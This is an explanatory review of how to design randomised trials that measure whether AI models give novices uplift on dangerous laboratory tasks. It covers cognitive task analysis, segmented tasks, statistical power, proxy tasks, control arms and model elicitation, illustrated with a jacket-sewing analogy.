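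The researchers picked out the decisions in this document and combined them with the actions into a checklist of 17 steps. Some steps are actions, such as positioning the patient, while others involve judgment, such as deciding whether the procedure is justified and confirming that the tube is in the right place. The checklist became the basis for a lecture, a script for the instructor and a guide for students to use while practising.

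Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to either this course or the usual one. Both groups had a lecture, a demonstration and guided practice on a model. Five surgeons who did not know which course each person had taken then watched them perform the procedure. Those who had taken the new course scored an average of 17.75 out of 19, compared with 15.14 for the others, a statistically significant difference. They were also more confident, especially about recognising when not to do the procedure. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test of the procedure.

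The interviews may not be the only reason for the higher scores. The new course's instructor was one of the six surgeons the researchers had interviewed, and had therefore spent hours thinking about the procedure. Students on that course also practised with a guide based on the judges' scoring checklist. They may have learned to do what was on the list without becoming much better at the procedure in other respects.

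The checklist also has no entries for the cues that experts rely on or the mistakes that novices commonly make. Militello describes a project at Cincinnati Children's Hospital that did list cues, in this case for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection whose early signs are easy to miss. A team used the critical decision method to interview four interns, four more senior trainees and six experienced doctors about real patients. The 14 interviews produced 23 cases. At least two analysts independently listed the cues in each case, then agreed on a final list. Doctors had different ways of judging one important sign, how quickly colour returns to pressed skin, so the team listed those methods separately.

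The team used the cases to build six training scenarios with a mannequin. They put ice around its hands and feet because cold limbs were one of the cues, and they let some patients deteriorate slowly, as the real ones had. One scenario first looked like simple fluid loss, to show trainees how an obvious diagnosis can mislead them, and in another the patient did not have sepsis.

The evidence that this training works is much weaker than the analysis behind it. When 18 doctors tried the scenarios, they recognised sepsis in only 19 of 54 attempts. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95% interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the experts may have been no better. Senior staff later said trainees had improved, and Militello notes that some hospital units without the training missed several cases. Those units may have differed in other ways, and nobody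 compared trained doctors with a control group.

### Does the training help?

*Cognitive Task Analysis–Based Training* (Tofel-Grehl and Feldon, 2013) combined the results of studies from several fields. On average, people whose training was based on cognitive task analysis scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than those with other training, which is a large effect for a teaching method. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group would score higher than about 81% of the second.

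The average depends on what the original studies compared. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that earlier studies often changed both the source of the content and the lesson design. A course based on careful interviews may also be better organised, which would help students even if it contained no new knowledge. Combining many such studies makes the average more precise but doesn't remove this problem.

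*Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021), a later review of 12 studies with 327 participants, found even larger gains. In the four trials that the reviewers could combine on surgical trainees' technical skill, the training raised scores by 2.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 2.96). Procedural knowledge rose by 1.36 standard deviations. The trials were small, and in one the control group had a printed manual while the training group had an interactive website, so the medium could explain some of the gain.

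The results for beginners were less encouraging. Neither of the two studies that tested only medical students found a significant improvement in technical skill. Edwards and colleagues suggest that people may need some basic surgical knowledge before they can use an expert's advice about decisions. This fits the suggestion that people with some training in biology gain more from language models than complete novices do. But neither of the student studies reported how its developers had obtained the experts' knowledge, so the students may instead have gained little because the materials were poor.

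Even the positive results don't show that a better description can replace demonstration and practice. In the trial by Campbell and colleagues, both groups also watched a demonstration and practised with an instructor. The findings suggest that a better description can make practice more productive.

### Cost, judgment and disagreement

Good interviews take a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise, and their own small study took about 30 hours. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends a larger effort, typically expected to involve more than 15 experts and last three to six months. Most methods were also designed for small groups. Militello, Salwei and colleagues studied 102 anaesthetists at several sites and had difficulty getting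 a large team of interviewers to work in the same way (*Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*).

The result also depends on who does the analysis. Militello and colleagues tested this with 23 graduate students who had never done a cognitive task analysis. About half learned the three ACTA interviews in a six-hour workshop, and the rest planned their own interviews. Each student led one interview and watched another, with either fire commanders or navy electronic warfare specialists, and then wrote training materials. The ACTA interviews produced the right kind of information, as more than 90% of the entries in the students' tables concerned thinking rather than simple facts or actions. An expert judged 92% of the students' learning objectives for firefighters to be accurate, but another expert accepted only 54% of those for electronic warfare, where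 students had trouble with the technical language.

However, the researchers found few differences between the students who used ACTA and those who planned their own interviews. The groups were small, and all the students had learned what kind of information to look for, which may matter more than the exact questions. Students who used the same method also mostly produced different lists. Each student had seen only two interviews, whereas Militello and colleagues normally recommend interviewing three to five experts, so a fuller analysis might be more consistent. They acknowledge that there was no established way to measure reliability.

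Experts disagree about what matters. Two electronic warfare instructors who rated the importance of students' changes to a training manual agreed only 34% of the time, about what random guessing on a three-point scale would produce. The two had served on different types of ship and taught different courses. A list merged from several experts can hide such differences, especially since, as Klein and MacGregor warn, experts may avoid contradicting one another for professional reasons. Choosing better experts is not easy either, because rank and years of experience are imperfect guides to skill.

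For skills that leave a written record, interviews may not be the best way to uncover unspoken knowledge. In the tutoring experiment by Cho and colleagues, a guide based on interviews helped people less than GPT-4o's steps did.

For studying novices, the most serious limitation of cognitive task analysis is that it describes what experts know but doesn't show which gaps in that knowledge make people fail. Suppose interviews with tailors reveal 30 cues and decisions involved in setting a sleeve. Beginners might guess 20 of them, manage without another nine and fail because they lack the last one. The list doesn't include success rates, so it can't show which one that is. The interviewer can ask which mistakes novices make, but the answers are experts' opinions, and the virologists who forecast the results of Active Site's trial badly overestimated how many beginners would succeed.

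Researchers can reduce this problem by studying novices as well, as the sepsis team did. If a tailor and a beginner work through the same scenario, the analyst can see which cues only the tailor notices. But a beginner can differ from a tailor in many ways and still make a wearable jacket, so the comparison doesn't show which differences matter. To find that out, researchers would have to give some beginners the missing cue or skill and see whether more of them finish.

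## Using task analysis to design an uplift trial

No public uplift trial appears to have reported a formal cognitive task analysis. Hong and colleagues and Romero-Severson and colleagues describe their trials in detail but don't mention one. Companies may have done such work privately.

Published trials nevertheless do some of a task analyst's work informally.

| Step in a task analysis | Closest practice in published trials | What a full analysis would add |
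|---|---|---|
| Divide the goal into steps | Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and Gupta and colleagues had experts score written plans stage by stage | Links between the steps and other routes to the goal |
| Set a standard for each step | Hong and colleagues gave each task a success standard and an easier milestone | Reasons to think that people who pass the milestone are likelier to finish |
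| Find the difficult decisions | Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilot tests | Interviews about cues and common mistakes |
| Record people at work | Active Site kept notebooks, chat logs and search histories, and Los Alamos used observers | People's reasons for each decision |

A task analysis could be most useful for deciding what to record. An analyst who listed the decisions in Active Site's cloning task would probably have distinguished the pieces people requested from the pieces they used. The planning failures might then have appeared in the first paper instead of in a reanalysis. Reading a few pilot participants' notebooks might have revealed the same problem with less effort, though, and no one has compared the two approaches.

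The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommend collecting think-aloud records, screen recordings, chat logs and interviews alongside the numerical results, to learn how and why an effect occurred. These include much of the material that a task analyst would want. The guidelines are still a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

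### The Los Alamos criteria

After their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues proposed five criteria for choosing a laboratory procedure for an uplift trial. In order of importance, the procedure should be safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective.

A safe procedure involves no hazardous materials and cannot produce any through a likely mistake. For example, if two cleaning fluids were dangerous when mixed, the organisers of a sewing trial would have to keep one of them out of the room, because leaving that step out of the instructions would not be enough. Romero-Severson and colleagues also want observers present at all times and a formal ethics review.

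A useful task for an uplift trial has to be hard without a model and feasible for at least some people with one. The criterion for a resolving procedure covers only the first condition, that almost nobody can finish it without a model. This condition matters because there is little room for uplift if most of the control arm succeeds. The pilot's own procedure didn't meet it. Active Site's core tasks met it well, but the trial ran into a floor effect because few people finished them even with models. Researchers can't be sure that a task meets both conditions until they run the trial.

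Romero-Severson and colleagues expect that finding an ideal procedure would take an immense amount of testing. They suggest making a suitable one harder with a short time limit, incomplete supplies or mislabelled samples. In the jacket trial, the organisers might label a stretchy cloth as linen, and a chatbot might help a beginner work out why the seams ripple. This would test error recovery directly, but it would measure help with an obstacle the organisers had invented, which may not be one that stops novices in practice.

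A representative procedure fits an explicit threat model, which describes the attacker's skills, aims and resources. A trial about a lone amateur, for example, should not depend on expensive equipment. The choice of equipment also matters because the early version of ChatGPT used at Los Alamos often gave bad advice about particular machines.

Objectivity means depending as little as possible on an observer's judgment. Researchers should measure a product instead of noting that it looks good, and observers should record what people do with the model without guessing what they think or feel. This last rule conflicts with cognitive task analysis, which aims to find out how people think, but researchers can avoid much of the conflict by asking participants to write down their own judgments.

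### What segments reveal and what they hide

In a segmented procedure, people can attempt each part even if they failed the one before. In the first jacket example, only about 22 of 100 beginners reach the lining, the last of the four steps. If a tailor instead gave everyone correctly made pieces at the start of each step, all 100 would attempt the lining. With a lining success rate near 60%, the margin of error on that rate would fall from about 20 percentage points to about 10. The two arms would also stay comparable at every step, because nobody would have dropped out.

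However, such a trial measures each segment's success rate among all beginners, rather than only those who could complete the earlier segments unaided. Suppose 45% of all beginners can fit a lining, but the figure is 60% among those who could set the sleeves unaided. Multiplying the trial's four segment rates then gives a finishing rate of about 10%, while the true rate is 13%, because the people who reach the lining are better sewers than average.

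Segments also leave integration untested, because nobody has to fit a lining to a jacket they made themselves. Beginners may also learn from the prepared pieces, since a jacket with well-set sleeves shows them how sleeves should look. When every segment is easier than the same step in the full task, the product of the success rates will overestimate how many people can finish. Excluding nobody causes an error in the opposite direction, and a trial made only of segments can't show which error is larger.

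Full segmentation remains a proposal. The Los Alamos pilot did not use it, and Active Site used it only in part. Active Site gave people who had failed at cloning the materials they needed to attempt the final core task, and after ten days it let people who had not passed the warm-up move on. But it still required people to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt the final core task.

Researchers could still test integration by first letting everyone try to make the whole jacket alone. They would hand out correct pieces only when someone was stuck, and would count separately anyone who finished without help. This would take longer, and people would reach the later segments with more practice. For a task closer to a dangerous one, researchers may not want to teach participants to join the steps, so they would need a project that is harmless from beginning to end.

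*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, reports a similar trade-off. Several people with experience of uplift studies said that a trial can either follow a whole pathway or examine particular steps in depth. They also had to decide whether to let participants choose their own methods, which is realistic but requires more equipment.

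A trial that requires one method can overlook an easier one. Suppose 30% of beginners can set a sleeve, and half of the others could use a simpler design in which the sleeve and body are cut as one piece. Then 65% would get past this step, and the finishing rate would rise from 13% to 28%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes the same point about estimates of biological risk: if people can go around a bottleneck, it protects less than a simple chain of steps suggests. A chatbot might help mainly by suggesting the simpler design, and a trial that provides only a set-in sleeve pattern would miss that benefit.

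### Final success or rich description

Researchers disagree about what a trial's main result should be. Some choose a final outcome in advance, register it publicly and test whether more people achieve it with a model. Active Site did this, using completion of all three core tasks as the outcome. The argument for measuring a final outcome is that an attacker who completes most of a weapon has caused none of the intended harm. Registering the outcome also stops researchers from presenting the most striking of many results as the purpose of the trial.

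Romero-Severson and colleagues reject this approach for uplift studies. They argue that people differ too much in ability and motivation, and that outcomes are too hard to measure, for formal significance tests to make sense. They prefer a detailed record of how people use the model, including the number and type of mistakes in each segment, and would give observations of behaviour as much weight as numerical results. In the longer term, they plan to run one or a few large trials to find exactly where uplift occurs, then develop cheap tests of those points for new models.

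Describing participants' work has already proved useful, because Active Site's notebooks showed planning failures that its endpoint could not detect. Knowing about those failures also helps predict what better models might do, whereas the finishing rate alone does not.

The case against significance tests is weaker. Random assignment deals with differences between people, and a larger sample reduces the remaining noise, so the obstacle is cost. Romero-Severson and colleagues also say nobody currently needs a trial to give a single yes-or-no answer. But Gupta and colleagues set criteria in advance for deciding whether a model gave material uplift. Where the results met or approached those criteria, Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before wider release. It could not have decided when to do so from a rich description.

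Their rule for choosing a sample size has problems too. They suggest that the AI arm should be about as large as one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 participants, which they think is enough to detect a 1% success rate. But how readily someone gives up doesn't determine how often a model enables success. And if the success rate were 1%, the arm would need about 300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

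Researchers who favour formal tests disagree about how strict to be. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives could mislead a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about false negatives, since overlooking a dangerous model could be catastrophic. They would keep the usual threshold of 0.05 and require a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern, such as a fivefold increase.

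The number of participants a trial needs depends even more on the size of the effect it is designed to detect than on the threshold. If 5% of the control arm finishes, a trial that meets Vaccaro and colleagues' standard needs about 75 people per arm to detect a fivefold increase, but about 700 to detect a doubling. At the 0.005 threshold, detecting a doubling takes about 1,100 per arm. Active Site's trial had only about enough participants to detect the fivefold increase.

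Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for trials that find no significant difference. These tests check whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Active Site's interval for the risk ratio had an upper limit of 2.62, so the trial gives good evidence against a fivefold increase in the finishing rate, but not against a doubling.

The two approaches are compatible. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves want researchers to develop theories of how models help, for example by supplying information or speeding up work, so they can predict the effects of later models. A trial can register one final outcome and also collect notebooks, as long as researchers don't treat patterns they notice in the notebooks as confirmed results.

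### Ordered steps as a middle course

A trial can also score people by the furthest step they reach. Hong and colleagues preregistered a milestone for each task, but the milestones came too late in the tasks to distinguish people who had made good early progress from people who had hardly begun. The researchers added an exploratory analysis of the 22 steps using ordinal regression, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between them. The regression estimates a single odds ratio for getting further.

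For example, in the harder version of the jacket task, only 5% of those who reach the lining can fit it. The chatbot doubles the success rate for sleeves and changes nothing else.

| Step | Past this step, control arm (of 100) | Past this step, AI arm (of 100) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the cloth | 90 | 90 | 1.0 |
| Joining the body | 72 | 72 | 1.0 |
| Setting the sleeves | 22 | 43 | 2.7 |
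| Fitting the lining | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |

Ordinal regression uses data from everyone, not just the three people who finish, and gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, which is borderline statistically significant. This is better than comparing finished jackets, but the method assumes that the chatbot helps equally at every step, so it averages the large effect on sleeves with zero effect on cutting and joining. If the researchers had chosen the sleeves in advance as the step to compare, they would have compared 43 people with 22, a gap that chance alone would produce in fewer than 1 in 500 trials.

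The best statistical argument for doing a task analysis first is that it could identify the one milestone worth registering. But if the analysts chose the body of the jacket as the milestone instead, the trial would find no difference. Active Site's planners badly misjudged which tasks would be hard, so expert interviews are not a safe basis for the choice. Researchers would need to check the experts' answers against a pilot with novices.

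Researchers with step records may also be tempted to make many comparisons. If 22 unrelated comparisons each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 68%. Steps in the same task are closely related, so the true figure is lower. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks separately, because they considered each a distinct skill. Gupta and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, and also required an improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring scale. The improvement had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks and would report results with and without them.

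The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advise against searching for new measures after the original ones show no effect. Hong and colleagues' extra analyses carry some of the risk of doing so, though the team reported the null result first and labelled the later work exploratory.

The division of a task into steps is also partly arbitrary. An analyst could split cutting the cloth into marking, pinning and trimming, and a small early lead would then count as three wins instead of one. The standard for passing a step is partly arbitrary too. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for the final core task after the trial ended, because participants had received too little material to meet the original one. They made the change before learning which arm each participant was in, so they could not choose a standard to favour either arm.

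The most serious risk is that progress may never lead to success. In Active Site's cloning task, 78% of the people in the control arm who reached the milestone went on to finish. At that rate, the AI arm would have had about 17 successes instead of 12. The shortfall may be due to chance, but it shows how a forecast based on a milestone can go wrong. Ordered steps are therefore more useful for showing where uplift occurs than for estimating how many more people could cause harm.

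### Choosing a stand-in for the dangerous task

Even a well-measured result applies only to the proxy task. Researchers usually justify a proxy by judgment. Romero-Severson and colleagues, for example, reasoned that their harmless procedure resembled ones that could help an attacker. Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that good proxies are hard to build and that a proxy's quality is hard to judge. Many of them thought written plans were "highly dubious" as stand-ins for real threats. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans in their study, so the experts' ratings of the plans' chances of success are forecasts.

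Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how similar tasks are. In their example, experts would score each task on 18 features, covering the kind of thinking involved, the fields of knowledge, the resources and the risks. A formula would combine two tasks' scores into one similarity value. Researchers would then check across many pairs of tasks whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other, and use the results to estimate how far to trust a proxy task with a given similarity to the task it stands in for.

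Nobody has tried this, and Vaccaro and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration. In their example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the proxy is good enough. But the same assumed formula gives a 68% chance when the similarity is zero, so the method would be useful only if real data produced a very different curve. The standard for "good enough" also varies. In the main proposal, a proxy must explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, but in the appendix a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which explains only about 6%.

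A more basic problem is that researchers can't run this check for a real attack, because it requires measuring uplift on both tasks in a pair. They could calibrate the method on pairs of harmless tasks, but would then have to assume that the pattern holds for dangerous ones.

A proxy's overall similarity to the real task may also matter less than whether it includes the steps that stop beginners. Making a jacket resembles making a tent in most respects, since both involve patterns, cutting, a sewing machine and several days' work. But if beginners fail at tents because they can't make the seams waterproof, a jacket trial won't show whether a chatbot helps with that. A task analysis of both could show whether the proxy includes the steps where beginners fail.

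Shared tasks would make trials easier to compare. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the RAND edition of an interview study, lists standardised task libraries among the solutions practitioners are developing. If a library were public, however, participants could practise the tasks and companies could train models on them.

### The hazard of publishing bottlenecks

Researchers can match a proxy to a dangerous task at its hardest steps only if they know what those steps are. A detailed public list of them could show an attacker where to spend money, which expert to recruit or what to ask a model. But if researchers publish nothing about the steps, outsiders can't judge whether a trial tested the right ones.

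McCaslin and colleagues address this conflict in STREAM, a standard whose first version has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks. That version does not formally cover uplift trials, though an appendix offers preliminary advice on them. STREAM lists detailed information about critical parts of an attack as potentially dangerous to publish. Developers may leave such details out without losing marks if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in their report. They may also publish a sample question with most of its content blacked out.

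STREAM treats some mentions of bottlenecks as safe. In its reporting template, it asks developers to explain briefly how a capability could help an attacker, for example by describing how the capability relates to current bottlenecks. A company could therefore write that novices struggle with laboratory troubleshooting, but not describe the faults they would meet when making a particular weapon. McCaslin and colleagues leave cases between these extremes to developers' judgment. For uplift trials, they recommend disclosing as much about the task's design as is safe, including how the researchers chose it and whether they consulted experts in the field.

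Under this arrangement, a company could use safety as an excuse to hide a poor trial. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars as a warning about companies that report on their own products. An independent body's statement reduces this danger only if that body sees the full design and can criticise it publicly.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government institutes independently review trial methods before data collection begins and keep the trial plans in restricted repositories. Auditors could then check whether researchers had changed the endpoint, without making sensitive procedures public.

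Active Site relied on an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, who assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, so it was not fully independent. The paper gives success rates for individual steps, but the steps involve common techniques and harmless materials.

Researchers who use cognitive task analysis could divide their results in a similar way. They could publish the interview method, the analysis of the harmless proxy, and the shares of failures due to poor planning, poor hand skill and missed errors. They would restrict access to the comparison with the dangerous task, although outsiders would need that part most to judge whether the proxy was a good one.

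## Whom to test, against what, and with which model

A trial with a well-chosen task can still point to the wrong bottleneck if it has the wrong participants, comparison or model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers about these problems in July and August 2025, out of 53 people they approached. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse by an attacker. Three will probably never be public, for commercial or security reasons, so interviews are one of the few ways to learn about them. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and two of the paper's authors also worked on Active Site's trial. The interviews show which problems practitioners have met, but not how much each one distorts a result.

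### Participants who stand in for attackers

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they recruit students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ. Cost also limits whom they can recruit. One interviewee studied AI in legal work but recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

A difference in motivation can look like a difference in skill. Suppose 30 of 100 beginners set a sleeve within two attempts and most of the others then give up. The trial records a success rate of about 30%, although more determined beginners might have succeeded on the fifth attempt. An attacker may well be more determined than a student on an hourly wage. But volunteers can also be more capable than the people they stand in for, as the reasoning scores in Active Site's trial suggest, so trials may not always understate the danger.

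Paying people a bonus for success would make them try harder, but Paskov and colleagues warn that it also gives people in the control arm a reason to cheat. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers. They had little reason to use a model secretly, and perhaps less reason to persist with a hard question.

### A control arm without AI

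Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so researchers have to restrict the control arm's internet access in ways most people never experience. Active Site supplied laptops and phones that blocked these summaries and all known chatbots. Zhang and colleagues told participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summaries. Trials like these estimate what AI adds to the web without chatbots or AI summaries. A company deciding whether to release a new model also needs to know what the model adds to the AI tools people already have.

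A trial could give the control arm last year's models to measure what the new model adds. But a series of such trials can miss a large cumulative change, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. If each new model raised the finishing rate by a fifth, six releases would nearly triple it. A trial of the usual size would probably find no clear effect at any single release. Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners want shared conventions for control arms, and want each study to state which earlier tools it compares the model with.

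Some critics also object to the ban on posting questions and sending messages in Active Site's trial, since an attacker could do both under a false pretext. Researchers could allow both in each arm, so the chatbot would still be the only difference. The bottleneck might then change, because a beginner who can ask a sewing forum why a sleeve puckers needs a chatbot less. It would also be harder to keep AI out of the control arm, since a stranger on the forum might paste in a chatbot's answer.

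People in the control arm can use a chatbot on their phones, whereas those in the control arm of a drug trial usually can't get the drug. People in the AI arm may also tell them what they have learned. Both kinds of leakage make the model look less useful than it is. Suppose a chatbot doubles the share of beginners who finish a jacket, from 13% to 26%, but 20 of the 100 people in the control arm secretly use it and benefit as much as the AI arm does. The control arm's rate rises to 15.6%, and the gap between the arms shrinks from 13 points to 10.4.

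The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommend that researchers also estimate the effect of actual use, as a check. In this example, they would divide 10.4 by 0.8, the difference between the arms in the share of people who used the chatbot, and recover the 13 points. This works only if they know how many people cheated. Some practitioners therefore suggest letting participants admit to breaking the rules after the study, without penalty. Others separate the arms physically, as Active Site did. Participants break the rules less in a short, closely supervised study, but such a study is also less like a real project.

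### Models that change during the trial

While planning a cybersecurity study, one interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse many more requests, although its name had not changed. The researchers could no longer get the earlier version. The interviewee said that unnoticed updates over three months would mean "comparing apples and oranges".

Active Site added new models during its study to keep up with what the public could use. GPT-5 was available for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study, though only 11% of participants used it. If everyone in the AI arm gets a new model on the same day, the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing mixture of models.

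Such a change can also move the apparent bottleneck. If a better chatbot arrives in the sixth week of an eight-week jacket trial, it can help people with the lining but not with the cloth they cut in the first week. Chatbots will then seem to help more with lining a jacket than with cutting the cloth, even if the new model is equally good at both.

Companies could keep a model from changing during a study by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version. That depends on the companies' cooperation, and the fixed version may be out of date before the results appear. Researchers could still use it afterwards to find out why participants failed.

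### One route among many

Trials of dangerous tasks usually follow one route to the goal, since nobody could test them all. An interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Similarly, a bottleneck on one route may not be a bottleneck on another. If beginners who sew a jacket from a pattern fail at the sleeves, we learn little about where beginners who alter a second-hand jacket would fail.

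Practitioners suggest asking experts and decision-makers before a trial how well its task stands in for the dangerous one and what each possible result would imply. Publishing the answers in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss. But this doesn't broaden the evidence, and the people consulted may overlook the same routes the researchers did.

### Skill with the model

Participants' skill with the model also affects a trial's result, as Luca Righetti of METR warns. If people get poor help from a capable model because they use it badly, a researcher may wrongly think the difficulty lies in the task.

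Suppose a chatbot can raise beginners' success at setting sleeves from 30% to 60%, but only if they send it a photograph. If only 40% of them send one, the success rate for the whole group rises to 42%, and the finishing rate goes from 13% to 18% instead of 26%. A researcher who didn't know that most of the beginners never sent a photograph might wrongly conclude that setting sleeves depends on a feel for cloth that no chatbot can convey.

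In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model scored 60.5% alone on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, while novices using models scored 42.2%. This gap suggests that the novices did not elicit all that the models could do. Trials of bench work cannot make the same comparison, because a model cannot do bench work alone.

It is unclear how much weak elicitation affected Active Site's results. The training beforehand covered features such as image analysis but used no examples from the trial's tasks. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI arm used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people with more experience of language models gained more from them in cell culture (p = 0.12), but the trial had so few participants that it could have missed a real difference. They consider it possible that written tests exaggerate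 how much models help untrained people, and that their own trial understates what more skilled users could achieve.

The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether a failed cloning attempt was due to the model, a poor question or the lab work. To separate the first two, researchers could pose the same problem to the same model in an expert's words. A correct answer would suggest that the participant's question was at fault, and another wrong answer would suggest a limit of the model.

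Better training is the most obvious remedy, and Hong and colleagues suggest more of it for future trials. But results from well-trained users are a poor guide to what an average novice can do today, though they may be a better guide to what a determined attacker can do. One interviewee expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, and more among the same people after six months of learning about it. Researchers could test this by coaching a random half of the AI arm in using a chatbot. If the coached beginners finished many more jackets than the uncoached ones, weak elicitation was part of the problem. The coaches would have to avoid teaching people to sew, and groups half the size of the arm could reveal only a large difference.

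Researchers can also measure people's skill with AI before the trial and randomise skilled and unskilled users separately. Both arms then have a similar mix of skilled and unskilled users, and researchers can compare the model's effect on each group. But according to the *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself. Recruiting only skilled users avoids the need for these extra people, but the trial then can't measure the model's effect on unskilled users.

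Another interviewee thought that safety researchers often confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use the same model after a few years' practice. A trial can measure the first by recruiting ordinary users. To estimate the second, it could seat a skilled operator beside each novice, as some of the planning trials did with biologists. Measuring both takes two groups and considerably more money. Even skilled operators would show only part of a model's future use because, as Righetti notes, other people may need months to build tools that make it more helpful.

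### Novices or people with some training

Some critics think researchers are testing the wrong people. They argue that people with some training will gain dangerous abilities from AI before novices do, because they ask better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes. If so, governments that wait for a novice trial to show uplift will act too late. They also point out that some past attackers were trained. Aum Shinrikyo's members included science graduates, and the FBI's main suspect in the American anthrax attacks of 2001 was an army biodefence scientist.

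Defenders reply that novices are by far the largest group. Suppose one American in a million would try to cause a pandemic if they could. That makes about 300 people among the general public, but only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 people with biology doctorates. The doctorate holders would need to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed to cause as many attacks. American universities also award around 130,000 ordinary biology degrees a year, or over 3 million in 25 years, so about three of these graduates would try. They would cause as many attacks as the novices if they were about 90 times as likely to succeed, for example 9% against 0.1%. The argument is therefore much weaker against testing graduates than against testing top experts. It also assumes that training is unrelated to the wish to attack, which nobody has established.

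Novices also give a clearer baseline. Active Site could define a novice by a simple limit on laboratory experience, whereas "expert" might mean a researcher three years out of a doctorate or a professor with twenty years in virology. Righetti says people used to disagree strongly about how much novices could do in a laboratory without AI, and that later trials can now build on a measured rate.

Whether trained people gain first depends on which step stops them. Suppose a shirtmaker attempts the jacket from the first example. The shirtmaker cuts cloth and joins the body successfully 98% of the time and sets sleeves successfully 95% of the time. But shirts have no lining, so the shirtmaker is no better than the beginner at lining the jacket and succeeds 60% of the time.

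| Help from the chatbot | Beginners who finish | Shirtmakers who finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 55% |
| Raises success at linings from 60% to 90% | 19% | 82% |
| Doubles beginners' success at sleeves and makes shirtmakers' certain | 26% | 58% |

With 100 people per arm, a trial of beginners would usually miss the help with linings, while a trial of shirtmakers would almost certainly detect it, which supports the critics. But a trial of shirtmakers would miss the help with sleeves, which doubles the number of beginners who finish, because testing trained people gives early warning only about the steps that still stop them.

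CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay by an intern at the Washington think tank, describes the same idea with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given attacker. The ladder is what the attacker already has, such as expertise, money, materials and staff, and AI can supply some of what is missing. A state may have laboratories but lack a specialist's knowledge, while a novice lacks both, so the same model can make the harm feasible for the state and leave the novice far from achieving it. The essay recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. It gives no data on what each of them lacks.

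Anthropic's planning trials already use biologists with doctorates, but no public trial appears to have measured uplift among trained people at the laboratory bench. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies now. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research that could be misused needs closer oversight. A crossover design, in which each person does one task with the model and a similar one without it, can help with the differences between experts. Half start with the model and half without, which avoids the problem in Meta's cybersecurity trial, where everyone worked without it first. The design suits tasks that take a few hours. In a trial lasting weeks, people would carry too much of what they learned in the first task into the second.

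### Righetti's lessons from Active Site's trial

In February 2026, Righetti drew five lessons from helping to run the trial, the first of which concerns timing. AI companies usually plan to release a model within a few days to a few weeks of finishing its training, and four new leading models came out while the trial ran. Righetti therefore proposes separate trials about twice a year, to check whether the quick tests that companies run on every model still predict what people can do.

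This plan accepts some risk between trials, on the assumption that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial later finds danger. Righetti acknowledges that the assumption fails for irreversible releases, such as models with downloadable weights. Running trials twice a year may also be too slow. Active Site published its results six months after the last session, and the reanalysis that changed their interpretation took almost nine months more. Righetti mentions a continuous trial as another option, with new participants joining as new models appear.

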